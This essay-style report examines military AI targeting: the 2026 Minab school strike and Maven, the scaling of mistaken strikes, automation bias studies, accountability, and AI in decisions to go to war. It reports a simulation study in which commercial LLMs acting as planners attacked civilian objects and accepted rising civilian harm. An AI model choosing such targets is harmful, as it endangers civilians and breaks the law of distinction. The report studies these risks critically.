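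The fullest official findings come from a UN fact-finding mission, which reported on 17 September. It concluded that "the building of the school was the intended point of impact", according to Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). That rules out a stray missile or damage from an attack on the base next door. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission found that US forces had relied on intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site without adequately verifying it. The mission called this reckless and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would require. The duty to verify a target applies whatever software the attacker uses, so the mission could reach this conclusion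 without deciding what part AI had played.

The United States has published no findings of its own. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether staff had used Maven to identify the school as a target. In October, officials planned to withhold the Pentagon's report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Everything known about AI's part in the strike therefore comes from journalists and their mostly anonymous sources.

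Those sources agree most closely about the data. Within two weeks of the strike, Reuters (2026) cited two sources who said outdated targeting data might explain it, and a Washington Post story in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) pointed to a probable intelligence error on the target list. A later Bloomberg report, carried by the Los Angeles Times, described how the error had gone uncorrected. Walls between the school and the base had gone up by 2017, and a satellite image from 2018 showed a football pitch and play markings. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

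The same officials said that staff had entered the site into Maven with its old military label and that Maven had then listed it as a recommended target for the first day. Some personnel at US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the campaign, relied too heavily on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. The officials could not explain this expectation. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

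Later evidence does not support the suggestion in many early reports that a chatbot chose the school. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concluded that a chatbot such as Claude had apparently played no decisive role. The New York Times found that the strike had not necessarily involved Maven's Claude-powered functions, according to the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran*. The Decoder reports that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but this describes the campaign as a whole. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* points out that no available reporting establishes that an AI system decided on the attack by itself. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, has said that people kept the final authority over what to attack and when.

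Semafor's sources blamed people for the strike, while Bloomberg's blamed too much reliance on AI, among other failures. The two accounts are compatible, because people failed to correct the record and others then trusted software to catch a mistake that it had not clearly been set up to detect.

It is harder to say whether a slower process would have spared the school. Staff had reviewed the building several times over the years without updating the database, so the old methods had already failed. But US doctrine includes an optional check of the intelligence behind a target, called target vetting, which would have been easier to carry out with more time. It is unclear whether Centcom used it at Minab. After deep staff cuts, no civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

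### A small error rate and many strikes

The expected number of civilian deaths from mistaken strikes is the number of strikes multiplied by the share that are mistakes and by the average number of civilians killed in each mistake. AI may reduce the share of mistakes and still increase expected deaths, because it can increase the number of strikes so much.

At Kohavi's figure of 100 targets a day, a month of fighting would yield 3,000 targets. If the force attacked half of them and 5 per cent of those attacks were mistakes (an invented rate), it would make 75 mistaken strikes that month. At 50 targets a year, the same assumptions would give about one mistaken strike every ten months. To keep the number of mistakes level, the faster process would need an error rate about 1/730 of the slower one's.

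The comparison makes the software look somewhat worse than it should, because an air force that runs out of good targets doesn't necessarily stop bombing. Yuval Abraham, a journalist at +972, said that in earlier wars in Gaza the Israeli military had bombed the same places twice to keep up the pressure. Some of the extra targets may therefore replace worse ones, but others add to the bombing. An official who had worked on targeting in those earlier wars told the Guardian that Israel had not previously bombed the homes of junior Hamas members, but now attacked suspected members' homes regardless of rank. If a force works down its list from the most important targets, each new one offers less military advantage, and the same number of civilian deaths becomes harder to justify.

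Software also tends to repeat its mistakes. A tired analyst may misread one photograph, but a classifier that confuses a certain kind of water tanker with a launcher will probably do so wherever that tanker appears, until somebody notices the error.

The third factor matters as much as the other two. The strike on the school at Minab was the deadliest US targeting error of the century for children. If it had been the only mistake among the first 1,000 targets, the error rate would have been 0.1 per cent, which most engineers would consider very good. An error rate that counts every target equally doesn't measure how many people each mistake harms, so a force that wants to protect civilians has to check crowded places much more thoroughly than empty ones.

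### Language models as target planners

Maven mainly organises information that other systems and people supply, but an LLM could also propose what to attack. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, tested how ordinary commercial models behave in that role. In 90 simulations, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 acted for countries in crises that developed over several turns and were set in three regions.

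Two of the measures concern the law. The civilian target rate covers attacks on civilian objects, which the principle of distinction forbids. The dual-use target rate covers attacks on things that serve both civilians and the military, such as some power stations. Two others, the mean and maximum "simulated non-combatant casualty value", measure how much civilian harm a model's choices allow. They adapt a figure that military planners use for expected civilian casualties.

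All three models attacked civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent. LLaMA 3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, nearly four times Gemini 2.5's 0.90, and its mean casualty value was 28.4, against Gemini's 17.6. The models also accepted more harm as a crisis went on, with the mean value rising from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. Drinkall concludes that the level of legal and moral risk depends partly on which model is chosen.

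That conclusion is reasonable for off-the-shelf models, which are the study's stated scope. It does not predict how a system adapted for military use would behave, and newer models have replaced all three. The study also compares the models only with one another, so it can't show whether officers in the same simulation would have chosen fewer civilian targets. Its most useful result may be the rise in tolerance between early and late turns. A test that asks a model only one question would miss this rise, which matters because a real campaign lasts for weeks.

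### Can AI spare civilians?

The strongest case for AI as a protection for civilians is that it could catch errors like the one at Minab. Software can compare the latest satellite image of each listed site with the image from the day an analyst first labelled it, and flag new walls or a playground. It could also check each location against a public map. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, told the congressional commission that AI can help to verify intelligence and detect changes in imagery. Staff with 1,000 targets to check in a few days could hardly do all this by hand.

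Some of this work has begun. After Minab, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for anything that would disqualify it. A person familiar with the work said these functions had already caught some anomalies, but gave no number. Palantir also now uses civilian protection to promote its software publicly, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026). In Israel, a senior military source described an algorithm that estimates how many civilians remain in a building before a strike and shows the result as green, yellow or red. The source called the measurement "very accurate".

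Better information spares civilians only if commanders use it for that purpose. Feldstein observed that people decide beforehand how much civilian harm is acceptable, and the machine works within that limit. A commander who learns that 12 civilians are in a house may cancel the strike or approve it anyway. Richard Moyes of Article 36, a group that campaigns against harm from weapons, questioned Israel's claims of restraint, pointing to a whole urban area flattened with heavy explosives.

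There is little evidence so far from actual wars that AI targeting reduces civilian harm. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) examined early US use of AI targeting in Somalia. Civilian harm rose after AI was introduced, and Shabibi found no evidence that AI had reduced it. The version for the Intercept, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), makes the same point about accuracy. These findings are good reason to doubt that AI made American strikes in Somalia safer, but they are weaker evidence that AI caused the increase, because the number of strikes and the rules for approving them can change at the same time as the software.

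A fair test would compare strikes on similar targets, under the same rules, with and without the AI tool. A military could give the tool to some headquarters a few months before others, choosing the order at random. Investigators who don't know which strikes involved AI would then establish what each strike hit and who died, visiting the site or interviewing witnesses where possible. They would have to report total deaths as well as deaths per strike, because if the tool makes strikes much easier to order, more people may die overall even if each strike kills fewer. A simpler first step would be to run the software on old target lists that include known mistakes, then count how many of the mistakes it flags and how many valid targets it flags wrongly.

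To detect a fall in mistaken strikes from 2 to 1 per cent, with the usual statistical safeguards, investigators would need about 2,300 strikes in each group. That sample size is feasible, since US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran. Feldstein asked the commission to what extent the Pentagon was collecting such data. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed that the Pentagon's annual reports on civilian casualties should state whether AI contributed to each incident, which the law does not currently require.

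## Does human approval amount to control?

After the strike on the school at Minab, the head of Centcom said people had kept final authority over what to attack. Armed forces often give this answer when someone criticises AI targeting, and it is usually true. The Israeli officer who spent about 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets also had the final say. But approval gives people control over the outcome only if they can recognise a bad recommendation and stop it.

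### What the approver needs

To control a machine-supported decision, a person needs enough time to examine the case and some information that did not come through the machine. They must know where the system tends to fail. They also need the authority to stop the action, and must be able to use it without being penalised. These conditions depend on one another. For example, an officer with an hour to review a case but only a faulty record to read may approve the mistake with more confidence.

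The table applies the conditions to two people in the border war: an officer at the joint headquarters who approves strikes on launchers, and a minister reading an AI-assisted assessment of how the neighbouring country would react to an attack on its territory. The entries are judgements about typical cases, not measurements.

| Condition | Officer approving strikes | Minister reading an assessment |
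|---|---|---|
| Time | Fails when targets arrive faster than staff can check them | Usually holds, except in a sudden crisis |
| Independent information | Often fails, because reviewers share one record | Often fails, because advisers may share one summary |
| Understanding of the system | Holds in part, after training | Usually fails |
| Authority to refuse | Holds on paper | Holds fully |
| No penalty for refusing | Doubtful | Doubtful |

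A headquarters' lack of time to check targets is largely the result of its staffing decisions. If a proper check takes 15 minutes, checking 100 targets a day takes 25 hours of work, or just over three officers on eight-hour shifts. If only one officer is assigned, the average target gets less than five minutes.

Extra staff would not help a crew facing an incoming missile. Scherrenburg's *Human Oversight in AI-Driven Defence*, a paper from NATO's Command and Control Centre of Excellence, describes defences that can respond without human input once every subsystem shows a green signal. This is often sensible because a person would be too slow, but it is risky in situations the designers did not foresee. With such defences, people have to exercise control beforehand, as commanders do with autonomous weapons under US policy.

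Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, warns that a human in the loop can be "ornamental rather than meaningful". She argues that focusing on final approval distracts from earlier choices, such as how people prepare the data, and she prefers to examine human involvement throughout a system's life.

Her argument fits the minister's case well. Analysts and software choose which reports a one-page assessment reflects before it reaches the minister. The minister can question the defence chief and the head of intelligence, but if both their staffs used the same model on the same reports, their agreement is little extra evidence that the assessment is right. The minister may not know that a model wrote the assessment, and so may not think to ask about it.

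Rejecting a machine's recommendation can be risky for officers and ministers alike. An officer who spares a launcher may have to explain why if it fires, whereas a mistaken strike may never come to light. A minister who dismisses a warning risks disgrace if the attack comes. Accepting the recommendation is also risky. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) expects that leaders who followed a machine's recommendations into a failed war would probably face penalties ranging from censure to removal from office.

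### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias can lead people to fail to act because the system raised no alarm, or to follow its advice when it is wrong. In 2003, identification failures in Patriot air-defence systems contributed to two accidents that killed three people. The crews favoured the automated settings as a matter of established practice.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested how readily 9,000 adults in nine countries follow such advice. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing, and randomly varied whether the advice was right.

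Among people who received AI advice, those with moderate knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to switch. Their estimated chance of switching peaked at 25 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for those with the least knowledge and experience and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. People who trusted AI more were also more likely to switch. Whether the algorithm had been through extensive testing mattered more to people with above-average trust than to those with less.

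These results are weaker evidence of automation bias than they may appear, because the switching rate includes people who rightly switched to correct advice. Participants were also poor at the task. In five practice rounds without a time limit, they averaged 2.65 right answers, when guessing would give 2.5, so many had good reason to take advice. Horowitz and Kahn defend testing members of the public by arguing that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft, but those personnel train for the job and have a commander supervising them. The task is even less like the work of a minister, who has to weigh an argument.

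Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) ran the same experiment in May 2025 at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and reported it in *What is Human in Judgment?* Of the 529 cadets they invited, 236 took part. The researchers compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the comparison group in 9.0 per cent, counting trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent respectively.

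Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI explain why the cadets were more careful. That is plausible, but their data don't establish it, because the two surveys were three years apart and neither AI background nor practice scores predicted who would follow wrong advice.

The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5 per cent of the time, against 4.6 per cent). Kahn and colleagues regard this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. However, the "tested" adviser was no more likely to be right, so the cadets were trusting the description. In a real headquarters, the safety of doing so depends on how good the testing was.

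Lushenko's October 2023 experiment involved more senior officers but measured opinions rather than behaviour. Officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges rated their trust in AI in nine scenarios that varied its accuracy, autonomy, regulation and other features. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust rose from 0.59 at the lowest level of precision to 0.70 at the highest. Officers also trusted AI more for collecting intelligence than for strikes, and more when people kept some control over it. Lushenko presents these results as evidence about strategic decisions, but the officers had to imagine an army using new AI technology in a large war, which is different from advising a government on whether to start one.

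### Rejecting sound advice

People can also reject a system's correct advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion. In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead.

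In the West Point experiment, people seemed to reject correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues counted such rejections in 44.4 per cent of the cadets' trials and 45.1 per cent of the public's. These figures probably exaggerate the problem. The cadets' total of 516 trials is close to the 524 expected if the count included every easy round with AI advice, even rounds in which the advice confirmed a cadet's answer. Cadets who were already right had nothing to change, yet they would count as having rejected the advice. The researchers acknowledge that people may have kept their answers out of confidence rather than distrust.

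*Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) also suggests that soldiers don't simply defer to machines. It reported that US service members questioned the merits of teaming with AI in a hypothetical war against a near-equal adversary.

An armed force can't judge its approvers by how often they refuse. Suppose software recommends 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong. An officer who refuses 100 at random will stop about 10 wrong strikes and 90 sound ones. An officer who checks carefully might also refuse 100 but stop 70 wrong strikes and 30 sound ones. Both officers refuse 10 per cent of the recommendations, but only the careful one has much control.

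The harm from a refusal also depends on what the machine recommended. Rejecting a proposed strike usually spares lives at the target but leaves a possible threat in place, while rejecting a warning that a building is a school may kill the people inside. A force could therefore require a person and a machine to agree before an attack, and let either one stop it. If Kahn and colleagues are right about Aegis, that rule would have saved Flight 655. It would also cause more missed threats, which a ship under attack might not survive. The rule is less useful to a minister, because ignoring a true warning of invasion can lead to as many deaths as believing a false one.

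### The Lantos Commission hearing

On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the US House of Representatives held a hearing on military AI and human rights. The hearing notice lists five witnesses from human rights groups, research institutes and a university. None came from the Pentagon or its suppliers, so no insider was there to defend current practice.

According to Military Times, Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She told the commission that the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the system. She also doubted that someone supervising several systems could spot a wrong recommendation before it did harm. She said AI had cut the time taken for some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty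 International USA added that such speed makes it hard to establish afterwards whether anyone really exercised judgement.

Among the other witnesses, Joseph Chapa, the former officer, thought the debate focused too much on how autonomous a system is. He wanted policymakers to ask whether it relies on statistical inference, how it fails in a particular environment and whether anyone can audit its decisions. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment cautioned against blaming AI for every problem. Mysyshyn agreed in one respect, saying that if people build a system on the assumption that certain demographic traits make someone a lawful target, AI will not correct that assumption.

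The commission opened with a story from Kirkuk in Iraq. In 2004 an American squad leader, Nick Ellison, came across two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He saw panic in one man's face and ordered his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. Ellison could see them himself and had the authority to stop his squad, so he was much better placed than an officer looking at a list. Still, one story with a happy ending is weak evidence for human judgement in general, since the crew of the *Vincennes* also relied on human judgement.

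One of the witnesses, Deborah Brown, works for Human Rights Watch, which has campaigned on human control over the use of force for more than a decade. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks in June, also covers decisions made before final approval, including how to weigh expected harm to civilians. Campaigners usually call for "meaningful human control", while US Directive 3000.09 refers to "appropriate levels of human judgment". Lushenko points out that people often use such phrases interchangeably and that nobody has settled how to measure either. An armed force could therefore claim to meet both standards with very little checking.

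### Who answers for a mistake?

Suppose the officer at the joint headquarters approves a strike on a supposed launcher workshop, and it turns out to be a school. The officer relied on software that was usually right. The engineers who built it never chose this target, and the commander who adopted it could not have predicted this error. Punishing the software would be pointless. This leaves a responsibility gap, in which a mistake has killed people but no person seems to have had enough knowledge and control to answer fully for it. The Irish Examiner's *International treaty to curb military use of AI 'urgent and essential'* reports that Bonnie Docherty, a Harvard law lecturer, prepared a similar argument about autonomous weapons for an Irish parliamentary committee. She argued that it would be difficult to hold operators or companies accountable "for the unpredictable actions of a machine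 they cannot understand".

The usual reply is that commanders and ministers remain responsible for the systems they field. They may not foresee a particular error, but they can know that errors will happen and roughly how often. They also decide how many people check the output and how long each check may take. Kahn and colleagues argue that if staff have orders to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with senior leaders, not with a biased operator. Kahn and colleagues also think early reports that Lavender's users had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders accepted.

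In operations, this reply is persuasive as long as somebody keeps records, because investigators can then find out who set the cut-off score and who skipped a check. At Minab, responsibility seems to be spread thinly among many people rather than missing. Evidence is the harder problem. Chapa warned that investigators may be unable to reconstruct how a complex system reached a recommendation. The Pentagon's inspector general reported in May that the department had lost or reassigned staff who worked on civilian harm and stopped funding a platform for data on it.

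Criminal law covers only part of the problem. A commander can be guilty of failing to prevent or punish subordinates' war crimes, but software is not a subordinate, and an honest mistake is not usually a crime. Even without a criminal conviction, the commander may lose their post and the state may owe compensation.

At the strategic level, it is easy to name the person responsible. If a prime minister takes a country to war on a mistaken assessment, parliament or the voters can remove them. Proving the mistake is much harder, and the advice may stay secret until long after the prime minister has left office. The prime minister may also say truthfully that every adviser agreed, even if they all relied on the same AI model. So the person responsible may never be held to account. A government could make accountability more likely by recording, before it decides, which parts of an assessment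 came from AI, who checked them and who disagreed.

### Which remedies have researchers tested?

Training is the most obvious remedy, and Chapa called for more of it across the armed forces, with specialised courses for targeting and intelligence staff. The West Point results are encouraging but don't show whether training helps, since every cadet had received it. A proper test would give a course to a random half of a group and then compare how well the two halves told good advice from bad.

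The evidence on software design is somewhat better, though much of it comes from outside the armed forces. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make users think critically about the output and check it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Adding a paragraph of reasons to each recommendation could therefore make approvers less careful.

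More accurate software doesn't solve the problem either. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera reported that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. An officer who has seen 500 sound recommendations in a row has little reason to examine the next one closely. A headquarters could plant known errors among the recommendations, as airport security inserts images of fake weapons into X-ray scans. This would keep officers alert and show what share of bad targets they catch, but staff would have to remove every planted target before anyone could fire at it. Mysyshyn proposed testing systems under realistic time pressure and checking that operators can interrupt them.

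For ministers, who make few decisions of this kind, war games could provide a rough test. Organisers could give two groups of officials the same crisis and the same AI summary containing one false claim, but give only one group the original reports. They could then count how many in each group found the false claim before deciding what to do.

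## How could AI shape a government's decision to use force?

Toni Erskine of the Australian National University and Steven Miller of Harvard have edited two special journal issues on AI and the decision to go to war, one in 2024 with 12 articles and one in 2026 with 13. The contributors include lawyers, engineers, philosophers and mathematicians. Australia's Department of Defence paid for the project. Most scholarly writing on the question comes from this group or responds to it.

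### Two routes

*Computer says, "war"* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) describes two ways AI could enter a decision to use force. In *automated self-defence*, a machine takes an action that itself amounts to going to war. For instance, a government might let software answer a cyberattack by disabling the attacker's networks, because a human response would come too late. In *decision support*, software advises leaders, who still make the choice.

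With automated self-defence, people make their decision in advance, when they switch the system on and set the rules for when it responds. In Britain, the prime minister who made that decision could have left office by the time the system acts, and MPs would have had no chance to debate the conflict it started. Erskine's *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* collects policy advice from researchers. One of them, the law professor Ashley Deeks, recommends that senior leaders say clearly whether domestic law allows them to delegate the use of force in this way.

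Nuclear weapons are the main case in which governments have publicly rejected automation. France, the United Kingdom and the United States pledged in 2022 to keep human control of decisions on nuclear use, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on the same principle in November 2024. These pledges still allow AI to inform the decision, since a president who orders a launch after reading an AI-written warning has still made the decision.

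### Staff work and advice on war

The US Defense Department opened its GenAI.mil platform in December 2025 with Gemini for Government, a version of Google's AI model. The department said it would create "a more efficient and battle-ready enterprise", which could cover both administrative work and war planning. Scale AI, a US supplier, has been more specific, promoting its Defense Llama model to strategic planners as a way of understanding an adversary's vulnerabilities. This sales claim doesn't establish that any planner has used the model to advise on a war.

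Australia's intelligence agencies also use AI. According to Sarah Logan, a researcher at the Australian National University whose advice appears in Erskine's collection, the inspector-general who oversees the agencies reported that many were setting up boards to govern AI and trying to reduce bias from training data. Logan would like the agencies to discuss accuracy as well, and to try out tools in a test environment before buying them. The Australian findings are only roughly comparable with GenAI.mil, because they cover separate agencies rather than a single platform for a whole department.

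The same AI tool can be used for routine work and for advice on war. An analyst who asks a chatbot to translate a news article is doing routine work, and a colleague may well spot a mistake. But if the analyst asks whether a neighbouring country would fight and pastes the answer into a minister's brief, the answer becomes part of the advice on war. Summaries are harder to classify because they look like clerical work but determine what the minister reads. To find out how far AI has entered its advice, a ministry would have to record where the outputs went, because counting users would not show this.

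There is no direct public evidence that AI has changed a government's decision to use force. Erskine and Miller, in *AI and the Decision to Go to War* (2024), called its impact on such decisions "limited and indirect", mainly because agencies already use it to collect and analyse intelligence. In 2026 they acknowledged that their expectation of more direct influence was still speculative. Their closest examples are reported tests of systems that anticipate attacks, including some run by the consultancy Rhombus Power and a tool that contractors working with US special forces built to predict Taliban attacks. The Taliban tool was used in a war that had already begun, so it is an example of operational use. The lack of evidence is only a weak sign that AI has not influenced these decisions, because governments keep advice on war secret for years.

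Erskine and Miller nevertheless consider direct use of AI in these decisions "imminent and inevitable". They argue that AI has spread through medicine, criminal justice and aviation, that states want to match their rivals, and that technology companies now compete for military business. These are good reasons to expect officials to try AI, but weaker reasons to expect leaders to rely on it, because a cabinet, unlike a hospital, has few past cases to check its output against.

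AI used in military operations may also affect the decision indirectly. Maven allowed staff to prepare targets quickly before the attack on Iran. A president whose staff can work at that speed has a military option sooner than earlier presidents would have, and may be more tempted to use it. Whether this influenced the decision to attack Iran is unknown.

### A decision that no machine makes

In the border war, ministers want to know whether the neighbouring country would fight if they struck the enemy launchers on its soil. Software helps decide where to point satellites, and it ranks the border roads first because past images showed trucks there. The satellites find more trucks, so the roads stay at the top of the list. Nobody looks at the barracks near the capital, where the neighbour's army may be mobilising. This error is hard to notice because a lack of reports could also mean that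 the barracks is quiet.

An LLM then condenses the intelligence into a page. One report includes a warning that its author distrusted the source, but the summary omits it. Anyone who compared the summary with the original would see the omission, but ministers get the summary so that they don't have to read the originals. In Erskine's collection, Logan identifies a deeper problem with using LLMs in intelligence work, which is that they learn largely from online text, most of it in English, and agencies can't easily inspect the training data of a model they have bought. If the neighbour's politicians argue in another language, the summary may reflect what foreigners write about them.

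A government may be unable to tell whether an AI forecast was right, even after making the decision it informed. Suppose a forecasting tool estimates a 15 per cent chance that a neighbouring state will enter the war if the government strikes. If ministers decide not to strike, they will never learn whether the forecast was right. If they strike and the neighbour fights, the forecast may still have been sound, since an event with a 15 per cent chance happens about one time in seven. In *Integrators at war*, Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2026) give the similar example of a pre-emptive strike based on an AI system's interpretation of enemy troop movements. They consider it nearly impossible to prove such an interpretation wrong.

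Next, planning software ranks the possible responses, and staff send the top three, all of them strikes, to ministers. Paying the neighbour to expel the launchers is not on the list because the developers never included that option. Ministers could debate the three strikes without realising there was an alternative. Human planners leave things out too, but a minister can ask a general what the staff considered and rejected.

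Using several AI systems might expose mistakes in each, but it could also confuse a leader. Erskine and Miller point out that the United States has 18 intelligence organisations, many of which cooperate poorly and are likely to develop their own AI systems. In a crisis, the president might receive contradictory assessments or a compromise that hides the disagreement.

Government lawyers then have to justify the strike. A state that uses force in self-defence must report it to the UN Security Council immediately, and a state that strikes first will usually claim that an attack was imminent. If that claim rests on the forecast, any errors in the forecast carry over into the legal case. Erskine warns of "predicted permissibility", in which software gives one definite answer to a legal and moral question that has no certain answer, and so makes war seem more permissible. An LLM could also draft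 a persuasive justification for a war that ministers had already chosen, and the fluent writing might hide weak evidence.

### Four complications

Erskine and Miller group the problems under four "complications". One is that AI displaces human judgement. This matters because deterrence depends on each side guessing how people on the other side will behave. Leaders expect their rivals to feel fear, hesitate and signal when they want to step back. Software may do none of this, and leaders may not know that it is involved in a rival's decisions.

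In a brief in Erskine's collection, Deeks examines how international law would treat a war that began with an AI system's mistake. The system might have been badly trained or reacted unexpectedly to another state's system, or an enemy might have tampered with its data. In her view, the state using the system would probably have broken international law unless its mistake was honest and objectively reasonable, or another recognised excuse applied. Deeks also suggests that adversaries may forgive human errors more readily than machine errors. If she is right, replacing officials with a system that is only as accurate as they are would make war more likely.

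Officials may also trust the software too readily, a tendency known as automation bias, and lose skills they no longer practise. The sociologist Jenny Davis argues for "experts in the loop", meaning that senior officers and intelligence specialists should make the decision, with enough technical training to question the software. A technician might know how a forecasting tool works but be unable to judge whether its account of a neighbouring country is plausible.

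Erskine and Miller believe that chatbots will increase this bias because their replies read like the product of careful, even ethical, thought. They stress that an LLM does not seek the truth. That is a good reason for officials to check its answers, but to learn how often those answers are wrong, they would have to test the model on questions like their own.

Opaque AI could weaken the legitimacy of a decision to go to war. Citizens and other states expect a government to explain its decision, and it may be unable to do so if nobody understands how a system reached its conclusion. Britain's Chilcot inquiry could reassess the reasons for invading Iraq in 2003 because officials had left minutes, letters and intelligence assessments. Logan (2026) asks how investigators could assign responsibility if AI had replaced part of that paper trail. She would borrow rules of evidence from international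 criminal law, which can assign responsibility without complete records or certainty, so her approach does not rely on making the models transparent. This could help an inquiry after a war, but a parliament deciding whether to support a war needs the explanation beforehand.

AI also changes the organisations that adopt it. In an article on what they call "Borgs in the org", Erskine and Davis argue that a state with AI embedded throughout its decision-making may become worse at learning from experience. It would then respond less to criticism from other states and be less likely to observe limits on the use of force. Mitja Sienknecht, a political scientist, proposes an AI advisory body to help establish who takes responsibility for decisions informed by AI. Both arguments concern institutions that hardly exist yet, so researchers can't test them directly. Sienknecht's proposal has a practical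 advantage, because a government could adopt it even if Erskine and Davis are wrong.

### The people who connect developers and ministers

AI developers often know little about diplomacy or war, and ministers and generals seldom know much about software. *Integrators*, such as project managers, lawyers and specialists in how people use machines, connect the two groups. They tell developers what the users need, fit the system into existing procedures, and teach users how to interpret its output.

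Müller and colleagues use earlier technologies to show why the work of integrating new ones matters. Aeroplanes first flew in 1903, but no pilot landed one on a moving ship until 1917, and practical aircraft carriers required further inventions, such as ropes to stop aircraft on a short deck. In a more recent example, senior US officials discussed an impending military operation in Yemen on Signal, a messaging app, in a group that accidentally included a journalist. The app's encryption had worked, but one official's iPhone had stored a wrong number after an automatic contact suggestion. Müller and colleagues believe that trained integrators would have found the problem beforehand.

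AI advice on war is harder for a government to integrate than secure messaging, because ministers may be able to say only that they want good advice, and may never find out whether they got it. A navy that adopts a code, by contrast, knows what the code should do and may discover a failure when the enemy acts on the navy's messages.

*Integrators at War* (2025), an earlier version of the article, describes how office politics could make things worse. Ministers can overrule or dismiss integrators, so an integrator who finds a fault may keep quiet. Integrators also can't test a design as software companies often do, by giving two versions to large groups of users, because they have only a handful of ministers, who may be gone after the next election. The draft recommends compulsory training for integrators, regular discussions with users, and a status that reflects how critical the job is to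 safety. It also sets out ten "pillars" of responsible integration, from the first specification of a system to emergency plans for shutting it down. Müller and colleagues report that people have used the pillars in industry, research and teaching. Using them in a cabinet deciding on war would be much harder, because an integrator may have to tell a prime minister that a favourite system is unreliable.

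### Renic's objection

The just war tradition, a body of moral thought about when and how states may fight, includes the principle of "reasonable prospect of success". It holds that a state should not go to war if it is unlikely to win, because war ruins so many innocent lives that even a good cause may not justify a hopeless fight. Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, argues that relying on software to estimate the chance of success would make decisions on war worse, even though the task looks ideal for software.

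Renic accepts that people are bad at predicting whether a war will succeed. Leaders have repeatedly overestimated their chances of victory, and in 2022 many Russian and Western experts expected Russia to defeat Ukraine quickly. Software has no fear or desire for revenge, and it can process far more data. But it needs a definition of success, and each war has its own. Ukraine might succeed by retaking Crimea, by recovering the land it has lost since 2022, or by surviving as an independent state. The definition can also change during a war, so past wars are poor training examples for a model. One public ranking compares the equipment, finances and geography of 145 armed forces, but morale, will and luck are much harder to measure.

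Renic's deeper worry is that leaders given a confident numerical estimate will stop asking what a war is for. In Vietnam, American officials relied on statistics such as the number of enemy dead, and underestimated their opponents' willingness to keep fighting. Before NATO intervened in Libya in 2011, an advanced AI system would surely have correctly predicted a quick victory, but the country disintegrated politically afterwards. Renic argues that success must include a just peace, and that what counts as just is a moral and political question.

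An example with invented numbers shows how much the definition of success matters. Suppose a model estimates a 95 per cent chance of defeating an enemy army, and a 40 per cent chance that a stable government will be in place five years after such a defeat. The chance of achieving both is 0.95 × 0.40, or 38 per cent. Ministers who see only the 95 per cent figure may well approve a war they would reject if they also saw the 38 per cent figure.

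Officials could, however, ask a model about the aftermath of a war as well as the fighting. People made the mistakes in Vietnam and Libya, and a government that rejects a machine's estimate still has to rely on a person's. Renic's argument is therefore stronger against software that gives a single score for success than against software that lists the ways a war could go wrong. His claim that AI will erode leaders' moral judgement is plausible but untested.

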